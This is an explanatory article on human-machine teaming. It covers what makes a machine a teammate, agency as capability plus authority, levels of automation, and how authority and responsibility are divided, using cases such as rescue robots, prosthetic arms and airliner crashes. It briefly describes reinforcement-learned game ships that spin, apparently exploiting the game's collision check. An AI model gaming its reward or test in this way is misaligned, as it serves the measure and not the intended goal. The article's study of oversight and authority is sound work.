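# Authority to act for AI teammates, and how human and machine partners avoid harming each other

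## What makes a machine a teammate

In human-machine teaming, people and machines depend on each other and coordinate toward a shared goal. Researchers also call it human-autonomy teaming or human-AI teaming. They come mostly from human factors, robotics, computer science and psychology, and the US military has sponsored much of their work. Many machines help people without being teammates, so researchers have put much of their effort into defining what makes a machine a teammate.

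Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish teammates from other machines by comparing an autopilot with an autonomous wingman, a drone that replaces the trusted human who would otherwise fly beside a pilot on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on the autopilot's stability decisions, yet he treats it as part of the plane's controls and sets heading and altitude much as he'd pick a floor in an elevator. He can easily verify what it does because its function is rigid and predictable. Lyons and colleagues expect the same pilot to recoil at the wingman, because he gives up control to it. He has to believe that it will protect him and help when he needs it, that it recognizes the same threats, and that the two can communicate enough to keep up with the fight. Lyons and colleagues think the difference is one of kind, and they trace it partly to habits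 of cooperation that humans evolved while foraging and fighting in groups. This evolutionary explanation is more speculative than the rest, and the contrast holds up without it.

The wingman was a research topic in 2021, and by October 2026 the US Air Force was flying an early version. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, an F-22 fighter pilot gave broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, and the jet's onboard software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force wants 500 such aircraft ready for combat by 2032. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that these aircraft had flown in a multi-ship formation for the first time.

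### Automation and autonomy

Automation is technology that performs a preset function within conditions that its designer or operator has fixed. It can still be quite sophisticated. For example, Lyons and colleagues describe adaptive automation, which monitors a person's physiological signs of workload and starts a preset response when those signs cross a threshold. It has authority to detect the change and respond to it, but not to decide the contexts or conditions in which it operates.

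Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions toward a goal, including in situations nobody specified in advance. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming* (Funke, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) uses "agent" for an intelligent system with this capacity, whether or not it has a body.

The line between automation and autonomy is less clear than the two definitions suggest. Both kinds of machine run algorithms, and Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". Their example is IMPACT, an Air Force research system that lets one operator direct several uncrewed vehicles by calling "plays", much as a coach would. Software agents translate each play into tasks and reassign vehicles as things change. The system can be both automated and autonomous on the same mission, because the agents' response counts as automation when they react automatically to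 an event the operator agreed on beforehand, and as autonomy when they meet a novel demand in a way nobody laid down.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, uses the word "autonomy" differently. It defines autonomy as independent function, so the useful questions are "from whom" and "to do what". A spacecraft component that puts itself into safe mode when it detects certain onboard conditions is highly autonomous in this sense, but it looks like plain automation under the definition used by Lyons and colleagues, because its designers wrote the response in advance. The report's definition concerns independence in the moment, while theirs concerns flexibility. A machine can have the first with hardly any of the second, but a teammate needs some of both.

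### Taskwork, teamwork and interdependence

Taskwork is the part of a job that one individual could do alone, such as flying an aircraft, reading a scan or lifting a beam. Teamwork is everything that coordinates the efforts of several individuals, such as knowing who does what, passing on information and covering for one another.

A machine can do its own job adequately and still make its team work less well together. Lyons and colleagues report an experiment with a simulated uncrewed aircraft that needed a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator. In some teams a software agent took one of the three roles. Those teams performed about as well as all-human teams of novices, and both did worse than a team that included an expert. But the teams with the agent volunteered less information, whereas members of good teams tend to send one another what they need before anyone asks for it.

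Interdependence means that each partner's work relies on, or is affected by, the other's. The National Academies committee therefore does not count an infantry soldier's gun, helmet or map as a team member, even though the soldier may rely heavily on them. It also does not count several people as a team if each one separately reports to and receives orders from a superior officer.

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) borrow four levels of interdependence from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, members contribute to one outcome without interacting. In sequential work, one member must act before another can. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members at a time, and in intensive work everyone acts together. They sorted 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams and found none with pooled work, which fits the committee's view that separate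 contributions don't add up to a team.

The tighter grades make partners more efficient but also expose them to risk. In Team Space Fortress, a two-player game that Lyons and colleagues describe, one ship flies into the fortress's range as bait. The fortress opens its rear shield while it fires at the bait, and only then can the second ship destroy it. A human or a software agent can fly either ship. Whoever flies the bait ship accepts the danger because they assume their partner will shoot.

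### Three conditions, applied to a collapsed building

A shorter test comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, wanted to tell military testers when it is no longer enough to measure the person and the machine separately. A machine used as a tool handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction and completes only its assigned functions. A human and a machine are a team if they meet three conditions together:

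1. They pursue the same goal.
2. They affect the current state.
3. They coordinate action.

A team has to meet all three conditions. A person and a machine searching different sections of a conflict zone share a goal and both get something done, but Wojton and colleagues don't count them as a team, presumably because they don't coordinate.

The main example is a search-and-rescue team at a collapsed building. An autonomous drone flies overhead to look for survivors. When it finds one, it alerts a robot on the ground, which pulls the survivor from the rubble and carries them to a human medic.

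The shared goal is easy to state but harder to define precisely. All three work to save survivors, but they also have to put the most seriously injured first. A drone whose search routine favored the people easiest to spot from the air would be pursuing a slightly different goal, and it might be a while before anyone noticed.

The robot and the medic clearly affect the current state, since the robot moves people and the medic treats them. The drone's alert changes what the team knows and where the robot goes, which seems like enough even though the drone moves nothing. But a smoke alarm would also pass on that reading, so the second condition rules out little by itself.

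The robot sets off when the drone alerts it, without an instruction from the medic, and the order in which it brings in survivors affects the order in which the medic sees them. Wojton and colleagues list among the new complications of teaming that machines may set their own tasks and may implicitly set tasks for the human. They also warn that nobody can predict a team's performance from its individual members, so testing the drone, the robot and the medic one at a time would miss the failures that arise between them.

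A US defense workshop in July 2019 produced an earlier version of the scenario, in which robots also gave the medical treatment. In *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop*, Laird, Ranganath and Gershman judged the intelligent machines of that time to be "essentially tools, not teammates". They also said that a team member should be predictable and should tell the others when it can't complete a task, or when it has finished early and could help. It should keep track of its teammates closely enough to know when they expect its help, possibly without direct communication.

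### Five elements of a human-autonomy team

Lyons and colleagues set a higher bar than the three conditions. They require five elements:

1. Agency: the machine needs the capability and the authority to act when and how it chooses (other writers define the word differently, and none of this implies consciousness or moral standing).
2. Communication: it must exchange information with people, with suitable content and at a suitable moment.
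3. Conveyed intent: what it communicates must let the human understand what it is about to do and which goal that serves.
4. Shared mental models: human and machine need compatible pictures of the team's equipment, its strengths and weaknesses, the division of labor and the task.
5. Interdependence: each must take on part of a joint task that neither completes alone.

The fourth element, a model of one's partner, is the least obvious. Laird and colleagues explain it with two partners cooking a meal. They agree on the menu, divide the dishes and say when they'll need a particular pot. Each also keeps a running model of the other, and the better that model is, the less they have to say, because each can predict what the other will do even when the other stops to answer the phone or feed the dog.

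Lyons and colleagues call agency and interdependence necessary but not sufficient for a machine to be a teammate. The list rests mainly on research into human teams, plus some early questionnaire studies of how people see machines. In one of those studies, about a third of workers described the "intelligent" technology they used as a teammate. The questionnaires measure perception, which is separate from what a machine can do. People respond warmly and socially to Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, although it has almost no autonomy. An automated warehouse cart may plan its own work and steer around people without anyone feeling a bond with it.

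A machine's actual powers matter more for safety than how people perceive it, though perception also affects those powers. Lyons and colleagues argue that a pilot can work closely with an autonomous wingman only if he believes it is benevolent, meaning that it intends to act in his interest. Otherwise he'll spend the mission monitoring and second-guessing it. But a pilot who has stopped monitoring is also slower to catch a mistake. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) also treats perceived agency as a precondition for seeing an AI as a teammate.

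The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" will mislead users, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that keep the human visibly in control. The National Academies committee discussed his objection and granted that current systems fell well short of good teammates. It kept the metaphor, partly because military teams have long included animals and partly because the design problem is one of coordination. The dispute continues. According to *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of an AI teammate, much of what people label human-AI collaboration is really consultation, delegation or instruction. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports critics' complaint that such language can give machines credit that belongs to people.

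The experiments partly support the skeptics. In 18 of the 54 studies, the largest group that Hughes and Habli found, an AI makes a recommendation and only a human may make the final decision. Such a machine can give bad advice but can't act unasked, so findings from these studies may apply poorly to wingmen and rescue robots.

### Authority, responsibility and acting unasked

Authority is what a partner may do without further approval. It differs from capability, which is what the partner can do under given conditions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a July 2026 test in which a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The jet can evidently launch a weapon, but its authority is narrower, since the Air Force stressed that humans keep oversight of weapon release.

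Responsibility means being answerable for an outcome, whoever carried out the action. It doesn't travel automatically with authority. The National Academies committee notes that humans are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and that researchers generally want a human in charge of the team. It also rejects the idea that calling a person and an AI system a team makes them equal in authority. Lyons and colleagues make a similar assumption for military teams, with the qualification that leadership may shift with the situation and with what each partner can do at the time. (Engineers have long graded such divisions on scales called levels of automation.)

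The case for giving a machine its own authority is strongest when the human can't act. For Lyons and colleagues, a teammate's intent includes pursuing a partner's goals when she seems unable to accomplish them herself. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives an example: a guide robot must not let a visually impaired person cross the road when a car is approaching. A robot that waited for permission would be useless there. But a guide robot would be using the same authority if it mistook a reflection for a car and stopped its user halfway across.

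Wojton and colleagues cite earlier research in which intervention between teammates follows an inverted U, where some intervention improves performance but too much hurts it. Interrupting a partner can set the team back, but it can also be the only way to fix an error. It is hard to know in advance how much intervention is best for a given team. In 2021, Lyons and colleagues found little research on algorithms that could recognize a human's mistake and step in, let alone tests of whether a robot would diagnose the failure correctly and choose the right help.

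If a beam from the collapsed building falls on the medic and she can't answer, a robot allowed to act without being asked can lift it off her. But if the robot misjudges the rubble, it can also bring more down on her before she has a chance to object.

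## Agency as capability plus authority

Lyons and colleagues define agency as "the capability and authority to act when and how the agent desires", and they think it may be the most important difference between autonomy and automation. To lift the beam off the medic, for example, the rescue robot must be strong enough, and someone must have given it permission to start without her order. But a machine can have capability or authority without the other, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to desire anything.

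### Having one without the other

A powered prosthetic arm can illustrate all four combinations. *Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which a person controls such an arm one joint at a time, because the body supplies fewer usable signals than the arm has joints. The user has to keep switching between joints, such as the wrist and the elbow.

- **Neither capability nor authority:** a conventional arm converts muscle signals into movement by a fixed formula. It can't work out which joint the user will want next, and it has no permission to switch.
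- **Capability without authority:** an arm with "adaptive switching" learns the user's habits and predicts the next joint, but it only suggests the switch. The user still makes it.
- **Capability and authority:** an arm with "autonomous switching" makes the same kind of prediction and then changes the joint itself.
- **Authority without capability:** suppose a clinic fits the self-switching arm to a new user and turns the feature on at once. The arm may switch joints whenever its software picks one, but it has not yet observed anything to base the choice on.

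The last combination is the most dangerous, and a machine can fall into it in the middle of a task. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, discusses the first fatal crash of a Tesla in "autopilot" mode, in May 2016. The car hit a truck that its sensors had not spotted. Tesla promised to improve how the sensors detect moving objects in strong sunlight, which suggests that the car could do its job in some light and not in other light. Its permission to steer didn't shrink when the light got worse. (Tesla's position was that the customer is always in control, so the company would probably dispute how much authority the car had in the first place.)

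People can also change a machine's authority without changing its capability. In the experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant monitored four software agents that looked for targets, and had to make sure the agents identified them correctly. In the "consent" condition, an agent detected an object and marked its type, and the human then confirmed or changed the mark. In the "veto" condition, the agent did the same, but its decision stood unless the human changed it. The agents were equally capable of recognizing an enemy in both conditions, but the result of the human doing nothing was different.

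### What a machine can desire

Lyons and colleagues don't explain "desires". Elsewhere in the article they describe machines as deterministic and algorithmic, so the word can't have its full everyday meaning. On a modest reading, a machine desires something if it has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give this reading some content. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

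1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviors open to it
2. having goals, or a way of valuing outcomes, and spending resources on them
3. assigning expected values to the available behaviors
4. choosing and starting a behavior on that basis
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring its own progress
6. learning when results differ from what it expected
7. doing all this more or less without outside control

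None of the seven capacities requires feelings, although Chai and Railton list affect among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when the floor gets dusty has a low agency profile, and so does a sponge larva swimming toward the light. A grain of sand in a current has no agency profile, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva.

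For now, people supply most of the end goals. A passenger names the destination, and a driverless car works out the sub-goals and maneuvers that will get her there. Chai and Railton don't think agency has to work like this, since animals form and revise their end goals too. But this arrangement matches "when and how" in the definition quite well, because the machine has discretion over timing and method while a person decides what the action is for. Lyons and colleagues seem content with that division, and expect human-autonomy teams to take their overall objectives from a parent organization, such as a military service, and to weigh only the nearer goals for themselves.

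But knowing the goal people gave a machine doesn't always make its behavior understandable. Many capable systems learn by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting toward whatever earns a higher numerical reward. Lyons and colleagues describe ships that learned to spin as they flew in Team Space Fortress, the two-player game with a bait ship and a shooter. The ships may have learned this because the game checked for collisions only at a ship's center. The spinning was harmless, and a human shooter could still work with such a partner. But nobody had asked for it, and a player who tried to infer the ship's "desires" from its spinning would have learned very little.

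### Rival definitions

In a 2014 review of human-agent teaming, Chen and Barnes define an agent as something that has some autonomy, can sense and act on its environment, and has the ability and authority to direct its activity toward goals. This definition keeps the pairing of capability and authority but replaces desires with goals, which are easier to test for. It also covers more machines. A thermostat senses the temperature, acts on it and directs its activity toward a set point, so "some autonomy" is almost the only requirement that could exclude it.

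*Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2020) selects experiments using a definition that requires the agent to have a degree of self-government and self-directed behavior, fill a distinct role, and work interdependently with people toward a shared objective. Seventy-six articles qualified.

O'Neill and colleagues count a machine as partly autonomous even if it proposes an action and carries it out only once a human approves. Under Lyons and colleagues' definition, that machine has capability and some initiative, but it can't act on its own. Results from the 76 articles may therefore describe machines that had very little authority, and anyone applying them to an autonomous wingman should check which kind of machine the participants worked with.

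Mathewson and colleagues define agency without reference to authority, as the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals. They build it from five attributes: responding to signals in a predetermined way, adapting over time, pursuing a goal, treating the partner as adaptive, and treating the partner as having its own goals. The human and the machine each contribute whatever attributes they have. A "capacity function" relates this agency to the best performance the pair could reach.

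Partners have to work up to that maximum by accumulating what Mathewson and colleagues call communicative capital, meaning the conventions, predictions and knowledge of each other that they develop by working together. With enough of it, the pair can do more than the sum of what each could do alone, although they can also do less if they get in each other's way.

One experiment they review shows how this might work. Participants wore an extra robotic arm and had to move it around a confined space, as close to the walls as possible without touching them. They wore blindfolds and noise-canceling headphones, so they could rely only on the arm's feedback. In some trials they got no feedback, in others a signal when the arm touched a wall, and in others a signal based on the arm's learned predictions of contact. The predictive signal let participants use what the arm had learned about its surroundings,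 and it significantly reduced the current that the motors drew in hitting walls.

The account helps explain why a new pair performs worse than an experienced one. But it is incomplete as a definition of agency for teammates, because its five attributes don't include permission. An arm that suggests the next joint and an arm that switches by itself may predict equally well and differ only in what they are permitted to do. Mathewson and colleagues also acknowledge earlier research which found that giving the machine more agency demands more mental effort from the human, who now has to keep track of a learning partner as well as her own actions. They present their main claim, that more agency in the device will make the pair faster and safer, as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

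### Why agency comes with benevolence

Wynne and Lyons approached the question from the human side. In 2018 they proposed a model of "autonomous agent teammate-likeness", the extent to which a person perceives a machine as a teammate instead of a tool. It has six dimensions, all of them perceptions:

- **Agency:** the machine has some latitude to make decisions.
- **Benevolence:** it intends to help its partner.
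- **Interdependence:** its task and the human's depend on each other.
- **Relationship-building:** it engages with the human beyond what the task requires.
- **Communication:** it can exchange rich information, including social cues.
- **Synchrony:** it and the human share a mental model and stay in step.

Four of these resemble the five elements of a human-autonomy team. Benevolence is on the list because the machine can choose its own response. A pilot needs to believe in a wingman's benevolence for the same reason, but not in an autopilot's. The human partner can't judge such a machine by its past reliability alone, because it may face a situation unlike any in which people have observed it. A machine with agency but no regard for its partner is worse than a tool, and a benevolent machine needs agency to come to its partner's aid.

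Writing about trust in automation in 2004, Lee and See argued that automation has no intentions, so people who call it benevolent are really judging its designer. Lyons and colleagues accept this for automation but expect people to start attributing intentions to autonomous machines themselves. People could do so whether or not the machines have any intentions.

Lyons and other colleagues used an autonomous security robot to test how easily such beliefs change. They told participants the robot's "stated social intent", meaning what it was supposedly trying to do for people. Participants told of a self-sacrificing intent rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity than those told of other intents. In a related experiment by Panganiban and colleagues, students worked with a simulated robotic wingman. They reported a lower workload and viewed the collaboration more favorably when the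 wingman's messages emphasized its benevolent intentions.

These results support the idea that people care about a machine's intent as well as its reliability. They also show a weakness in relying on stated intent, since a manufacturer could add such a statement to a robot whose software gives no weight to human safety. It's also unclear what a robot gives up when it sacrifices itself, unless it has something like an interest in continuing. A human partner would do better to ask what the robot does when protecting her conflicts with finishing its task.

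### Measuring teammate-likeness

The six-dimension model led to several studies. In the survey where about a third of workers called their "intelligent" technology a teammate, the researchers also asked those workers why, and asked the others what would make it one. Four coders independently sorted the answers into themes. All six dimensions were prominent, but so was a broader theme of "humanness", the most common requirement among people who still saw their technology as a tool. Wynne and Lyons suspect that humanness may just be the six dimensions combined.

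They then wrote a questionnaire and gave it to 232 US adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market. Each respondent thought of the most technologically advanced equipment they used at work or regularly in their life, then rated statements about it from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Dimension | Items at the start | Reliability (alpha) | Items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
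| Agency | 10 | .75 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 10 | .91 | 2 |
| Communication | 12 | .71 | 6 |
| Interdependence | 12 | .83 | 0 |
| Synchrony | 8 | .80 | 3 |
| Relationship-building | 13 | .89 | 2 |

Alpha measures how consistently people answer the items that are supposed to measure one thing. If the items have similar variances, it depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r:

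alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten items, an alpha of .91 implies an average correlation between items of about .50, and an alpha of .75 implies about .23. So answers to the benevolence items were clearly related, while answers to the agency items were only loosely related. Wynne and Lyons used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, to identify and drop items that fit their dimension poorly.

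A reliability of .75 is respectable for a first draft. The correlation may be low because "agency" mixes capability with authority. A person whose software is very capable but must ask before doing anything would agree with some agency statements and disagree with others. This is a guess, and badly worded items could also produce a low correlation.

In a later study, participants read short narratives about technologies that were high or low on the six dimensions, and the scale detected the differences. Only interdependence, communication and team focus (another name for relationship-building) were uniquely related to people's commitment to the technology. Agency wasn't, which fits poorly with the view that agency is what most distinguishes a teammate.

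Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Is it me or is it us*, tested that view more directly in a preregistered experiment, one whose plan is recorded in advance. Each of the 94 participants experienced an agent at three levels of autonomy: none, partial and high. Müller and colleagues measured four signs of feeling like a team: whether people thought their tasks depended on the agent's, thought it had a unique role, saw it as a team member rather than a tool, and identified with the team.

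Partial autonomy scored higher than no autonomy on all four measures, and high autonomy did not differ from partial autonomy on any of them. This looks more like a plateau than the inverted U that Müller and colleagues describe, which would require scores to fall at high autonomy. Participants' comments suggested that collaboration and humanlike cues were what mattered once the agent had some autonomy.

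This is probably the best evidence here on how agency affects whether people perceive a team. Some agency seems necessary, but adding more has little effect. A designer who gives a machine extra authority hoping people will accept it as a teammate may therefore add risk without gaining that acceptance. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reaches a compatible conclusion about performance, which is that greater autonomy can help or harm it, depending on how people and machines share control and whether the human can still follow what is going on.

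### Can a robot meet the conditions?

Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots did not qualify as teammates. By common definitions, members of a successful team share mental models, put the group's needs above their own and trust one another, and robots of the time lacked the "humanness" for this. They recommended that designers let people and robots make up for each other's weaknesses, rather than replace people with robots.

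Wynne and Lyons reply that Groom and Nass considered objective features of teams, but people may perceive a machine as a teammate even if it lacks those features. Nass's earlier work supports them. In a 1996 experiment, he and his colleagues told some participants that they were interdependent with a computer. Those participants saw the computer as more similar to themselves, rated its information as better and conformed to it more.

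This reply is only half successful. It shows that people can treat a computer as a partner, which Groom and Nass had no reason to deny, but it doesn't show that the computer shares a mental model with people. A stronger reply would address each of Groom and Nass's conditions. Engineers can make progress on shared mental models, and some robots already infer a partner's goal and act on it. Whether a robot can put the group's needs first is harder to judge. If it has no needs of its own, it either meets that condition trivially or can't meet it at all, depending on what one thinks a machine can desire.

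Nyholm grants that machines have agency but denies that they exercise it independently. He distinguishes several grades of agency, each limited to a particular domain. A robot that roams a room and puts objects of a certain shape into a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings. An agent with principled agency also follows rules as it pursues its goal. If somebody watches over it and can stop it or take control, its agency is supervised and deferential. An agent with responsible agency can also understand criticism and defend or change its conduct in response.

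An automated car pursues a destination, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can override or reprogram it, so Nyholm credits it with supervised and deferential agency. It can't discuss its reasons, so it isn't a responsible agent. A person chooses the trip, so he compares the car to a small child raking leaves because a parent told her to, while the parent watches. The child may do most of the work, but the two are acting together, under the parent's authority. If she were playing with her toys on her own initiative, she would be acting individually, even with the parent still in the room.

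Nyholm's argument corrects the suggestion of independence in "when and how the agent desires", but it doesn't refute the definition, because delegated authority is still authority. Nyholm himself quotes a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board observed that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. Soldiers act on other people's goals and under supervision, but they can still be teammates.

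His account is weaker on what counts as supervision. In one of his cases the supervisors are engineers who monitor a fleet of cars and later update the software. They have real control over how the cars will drive next month, and none over the car that is about to hit something now. Chai and Railton point out that driverless vehicles must sometimes decide in a split second, with no time to consult anyone. Nyholm limits his analysis to machines that people can control, update or at least stop, and accepts that the collaboration may break down where they can't. A machine might satisfy that limit over a year and fail it over two seconds. (Who answers for the result is a further question.)

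### Perceived and actual agency

A machine's actual agency consists of what it can do and what people have permitted it to do. Its perceived agency is what its partner believes about both. The teammate-likeness scale and the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale, which *Toward RAPS* (2024) tested on 76 people, measure only perceived agency. On the second scale, people rate their agreement with statements such as "The robot makes its own choices". In the trial, the robot displayed different levels of autonomy when communicating with a human teammate, so the way it spoke could in principle change the ratings without any change in its abilities.

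Perceived agency affects the human even if the machine never acts. In two online experiments by Le et al. (2026), people who were led to believe that a virtual partner could act in a shared task reported feeling less control over the task. But they also showed more "temporal binding", an indirect measure that researchers take as a sign of a stronger sense of having caused an outcome. Le et al. attribute both effects to the partner's implied ability to act rather than its mere presence. It isn't obvious which measure to believe, but a person who feels less in control might also be slower to take over.

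Mistakes about authority can be as serious as mistakes about ability. Suppose the medic under the beam believes that the robot will free her without an order, when it has to wait for one from her. She may lie there without giving it. If she instead thinks the robot can't move without her order when it can, she may reach under the beam just as the robot starts to lift.

Accurate beliefs also help, as the experiments with self-switching prosthetic arms indicate. Expert users benefited more from the arm than non-experts. Users who understood how the arm learned tended to act in ways that helped it learn faster. Users also began to anticipate its decisions, often moving the next joint before they heard the cue that the arm had switched.

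## How authority and responsibility are divided

What the robot may do is decided in advance, usually by a designer who writes the permission into the software or a commander who sets limits for the mission. The medic under the beam can only guess what they decided. The same people also decide, sometimes without noticing, who will be held responsible for the result.

The oldest method of dividing work between people and machines compares their abilities. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues listed what people did better, such as improvising and exercising judgment, and what machines did better, such as responding quickly and repeating routine tasks. Engineers have used the list ever since to give each function to whichever side does it better. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on airliner cockpits, criticizes how designers using this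 method often automate whatever they can and leave pilots the remaining functions, which may not add up to a coherent job. The search for techniques that offer designers more than a description of each side's role continued in *Function Allocation* (2025), a review presented to nuclear engineers.

The Fitts list also leaves out permission, which is the other half of agency.

### Levels of automation

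Sheridan and Verplank's scale of 1978 covers permission directly. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce its ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out a job that the human has fully worked out |
| 2 | Helps by setting out the options |
| 3 | Suggests one option, which the human can ignore |
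| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not perform |
| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the human approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and tells the human what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to tell the human |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human |

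Up to level 5, nothing happens if the human does nothing. From level 6, the action goes ahead unless the human stops it. The step from level 5 to level 6 is the most important on the scale for anyone the action could hurt. Some of the other steps have little to do with authority. Levels 7 to 9, for example, differ only in what the human is told afterward.

A single number also can't show that parts of a task are automated to different degrees. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, making a decision, and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. *Teammates Instead of Tools* summarizes their advice as saying that designers can automate the two information functions heavily but should keep the levels lower for decisions and actions when the stakes are high.

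Suppose the rescue robot always scans the rubble and works out how the beam is resting without any help. Its designer still has to choose a level for the lift:

- **Level 3:** the robot suggests where to grip, and the medic operates its arm with a handheld controller.
- **Level 5:** the robot chooses the grip and lifts once she says yes.
- **Level 6:** the robot announces the lift, waits ten seconds and goes ahead unless she objects.

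If the medic is unconscious, she stays pinned at levels 3 and 5, and the robot frees her at level 6. But suppose she is awake with a broken radio and can see that the lift will bring a slab down on her. Then levels 3 and 5 protect her and level 6 doesn't. (Rules for choosing between acting and asking in a particular case are a separate problem.)

The National Academies committee reports complaints that scales like this one lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley reply that levels can change during a task and that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. Tsamados and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to pick the right level for a given context, and they think the scale has lost support even among its original authors. The scale seems most useful as a vocabulary for stating exactly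 what a machine may do. It doesn't show whether the machine is good enough to be given that permission or who answers for the outcome.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Frank Flemisch and his colleagues developed a scheme that covers both omissions, and applied it in HAVEit, a European project on highly automated vehicles. It relates four concepts:

- **Ability** is having the skill and the resources to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action or carry it out. It is close to capability, but the resources explicitly include time. A driver who needs two seconds to react lacks the ability to prevent a crash that is one second away.
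- **Authority** comes in two kinds. Control authority is permission to exercise a certain share of control, and change authority is permission to alter the shares.
- **Control** is actual influence over what happens. A sleeping driver may have full authority but has no control.
- **Responsibility** is a duty that people assign beforehand, to motivate an actor, and use afterward to judge it.

Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. So for each actor and each part of the task:

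responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

*Authority beyond ability* violates the right-hand inequality. If a car's sensors degrade in bad weather, the car can no longer handle the highly automated mode, so it should also lose permission to drive in that mode. In HAVEit, the mode became unavailable and the display stopped highlighting it.

*Responsibility beyond authority* breaks the left-hand inequality because the actor answers for something it had no permission to change. Flemisch and his colleagues call this unfair. It is also ineffective, because blame can't motivate a person to do what she isn't allowed to do.

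*Responsibility without control* is harder to catch, because a design can satisfy both inequalities and still have this fault. If a car does all of the driving but its driver remains able and permitted to take over, the inequalities would still allow the driver to bear all of the responsibility. The scheme adds that whoever has more control should carry more of the responsibility. A machine's share falls on the people behind it, such as its developers.

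HAVEit's designers deliberately broke their own rule once. When a crash was too close for the driver to react, the car could raise its own level of automation and brake. The driver kept the authority to override it, despite no longer being able to handle the situation. The designers accepted this because the law at the time required that drivers could always override an intervention. A legal rule written to keep the human in charge can therefore give authority to the partner less able to use it.

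Control can also go wrong when each partner's contribution is based on a wrong assumption about the other's share of the work. The two shares should add up to 100%. If the driver believes the car is doing 80%, and the car's software is set for a driver who does 80%, each supplies only 20% and the remaining 60% is left undone. If both instead supply 80%, the total is too high and they may work against each other.

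Flemisch and his colleagues consider the deficit more dangerous in a highly automated car, where a surplus mostly annoys the driver. That doesn't carry over well to aircraft. Johnson describes the 1994 crash at Nagoya, in which the first officer pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot, in go-around mode, was using the thrust and the horizontal stabilizer to break off the approach and climb. He felt strong resistance on the control column but didn't know that the go-around was causing it. The autopilot had no way to detect that his push was a reason to disengage.

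### When the pilot answers for what the automation does

According to Johnson, cockpit automation often separates authority from responsibility. The flight management computer steers the aircraft along its route, but the pilots are responsible for where it goes.

A mismatch like this creates work, because the pilots answer for the computer's actions and so have to keep checking them. People are poor at monitoring automation for long periods. If the pilots can't judge the computer's behavior well, they have to fall back on trust. When they trust it too much or too little, investigators tend to call the result human error, although the designer set up the situation.

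In 1985, David Woods described a worse version, the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which the human is responsible for the outcome but may lack the information or means to override the machine when necessary. She is at fault if she lets a bad action proceed, but even with an off switch, she has no good basis for stepping in if she can't tell when to use it.

Johnson applies this analysis to the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The chart and the computer's database used the same single letter for two different waypoints. The pilots were told to fly directly to one but selected the other, and the aircraft followed the computer's path into the mountains. The computer managed the path, but the pilots were still responsible for keeping clear of terrain. Johnson suggests that other tasks or misplaced trust kept them from checking. This mismatch between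 control and responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because the pilots did choose the wrong waypoint.

Engineers can use simulation to count mismatches between authority and responsibility before anyone flies. *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, by Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, develops measures for eight problems in dividing work, and Johnson's report applies the same framework to a simulated airliner approach. Engineers list every function and mark who has authority over it and who is responsible for it. They add a monitoring action to the pilot's work wherever the machine has the authority and the pilot has the responsibility. The simulation then records how many of these actions each flight requires and how long they take. Johnson ran it for four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual, and varied the scenario, the pilot's way of working and the pilot's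 maximum workload.

The count is useful because it shows the designer how much checking time each mismatch requires. But a pilot can spend that time looking at a display without noticing the error on it.

### What commanders delegate

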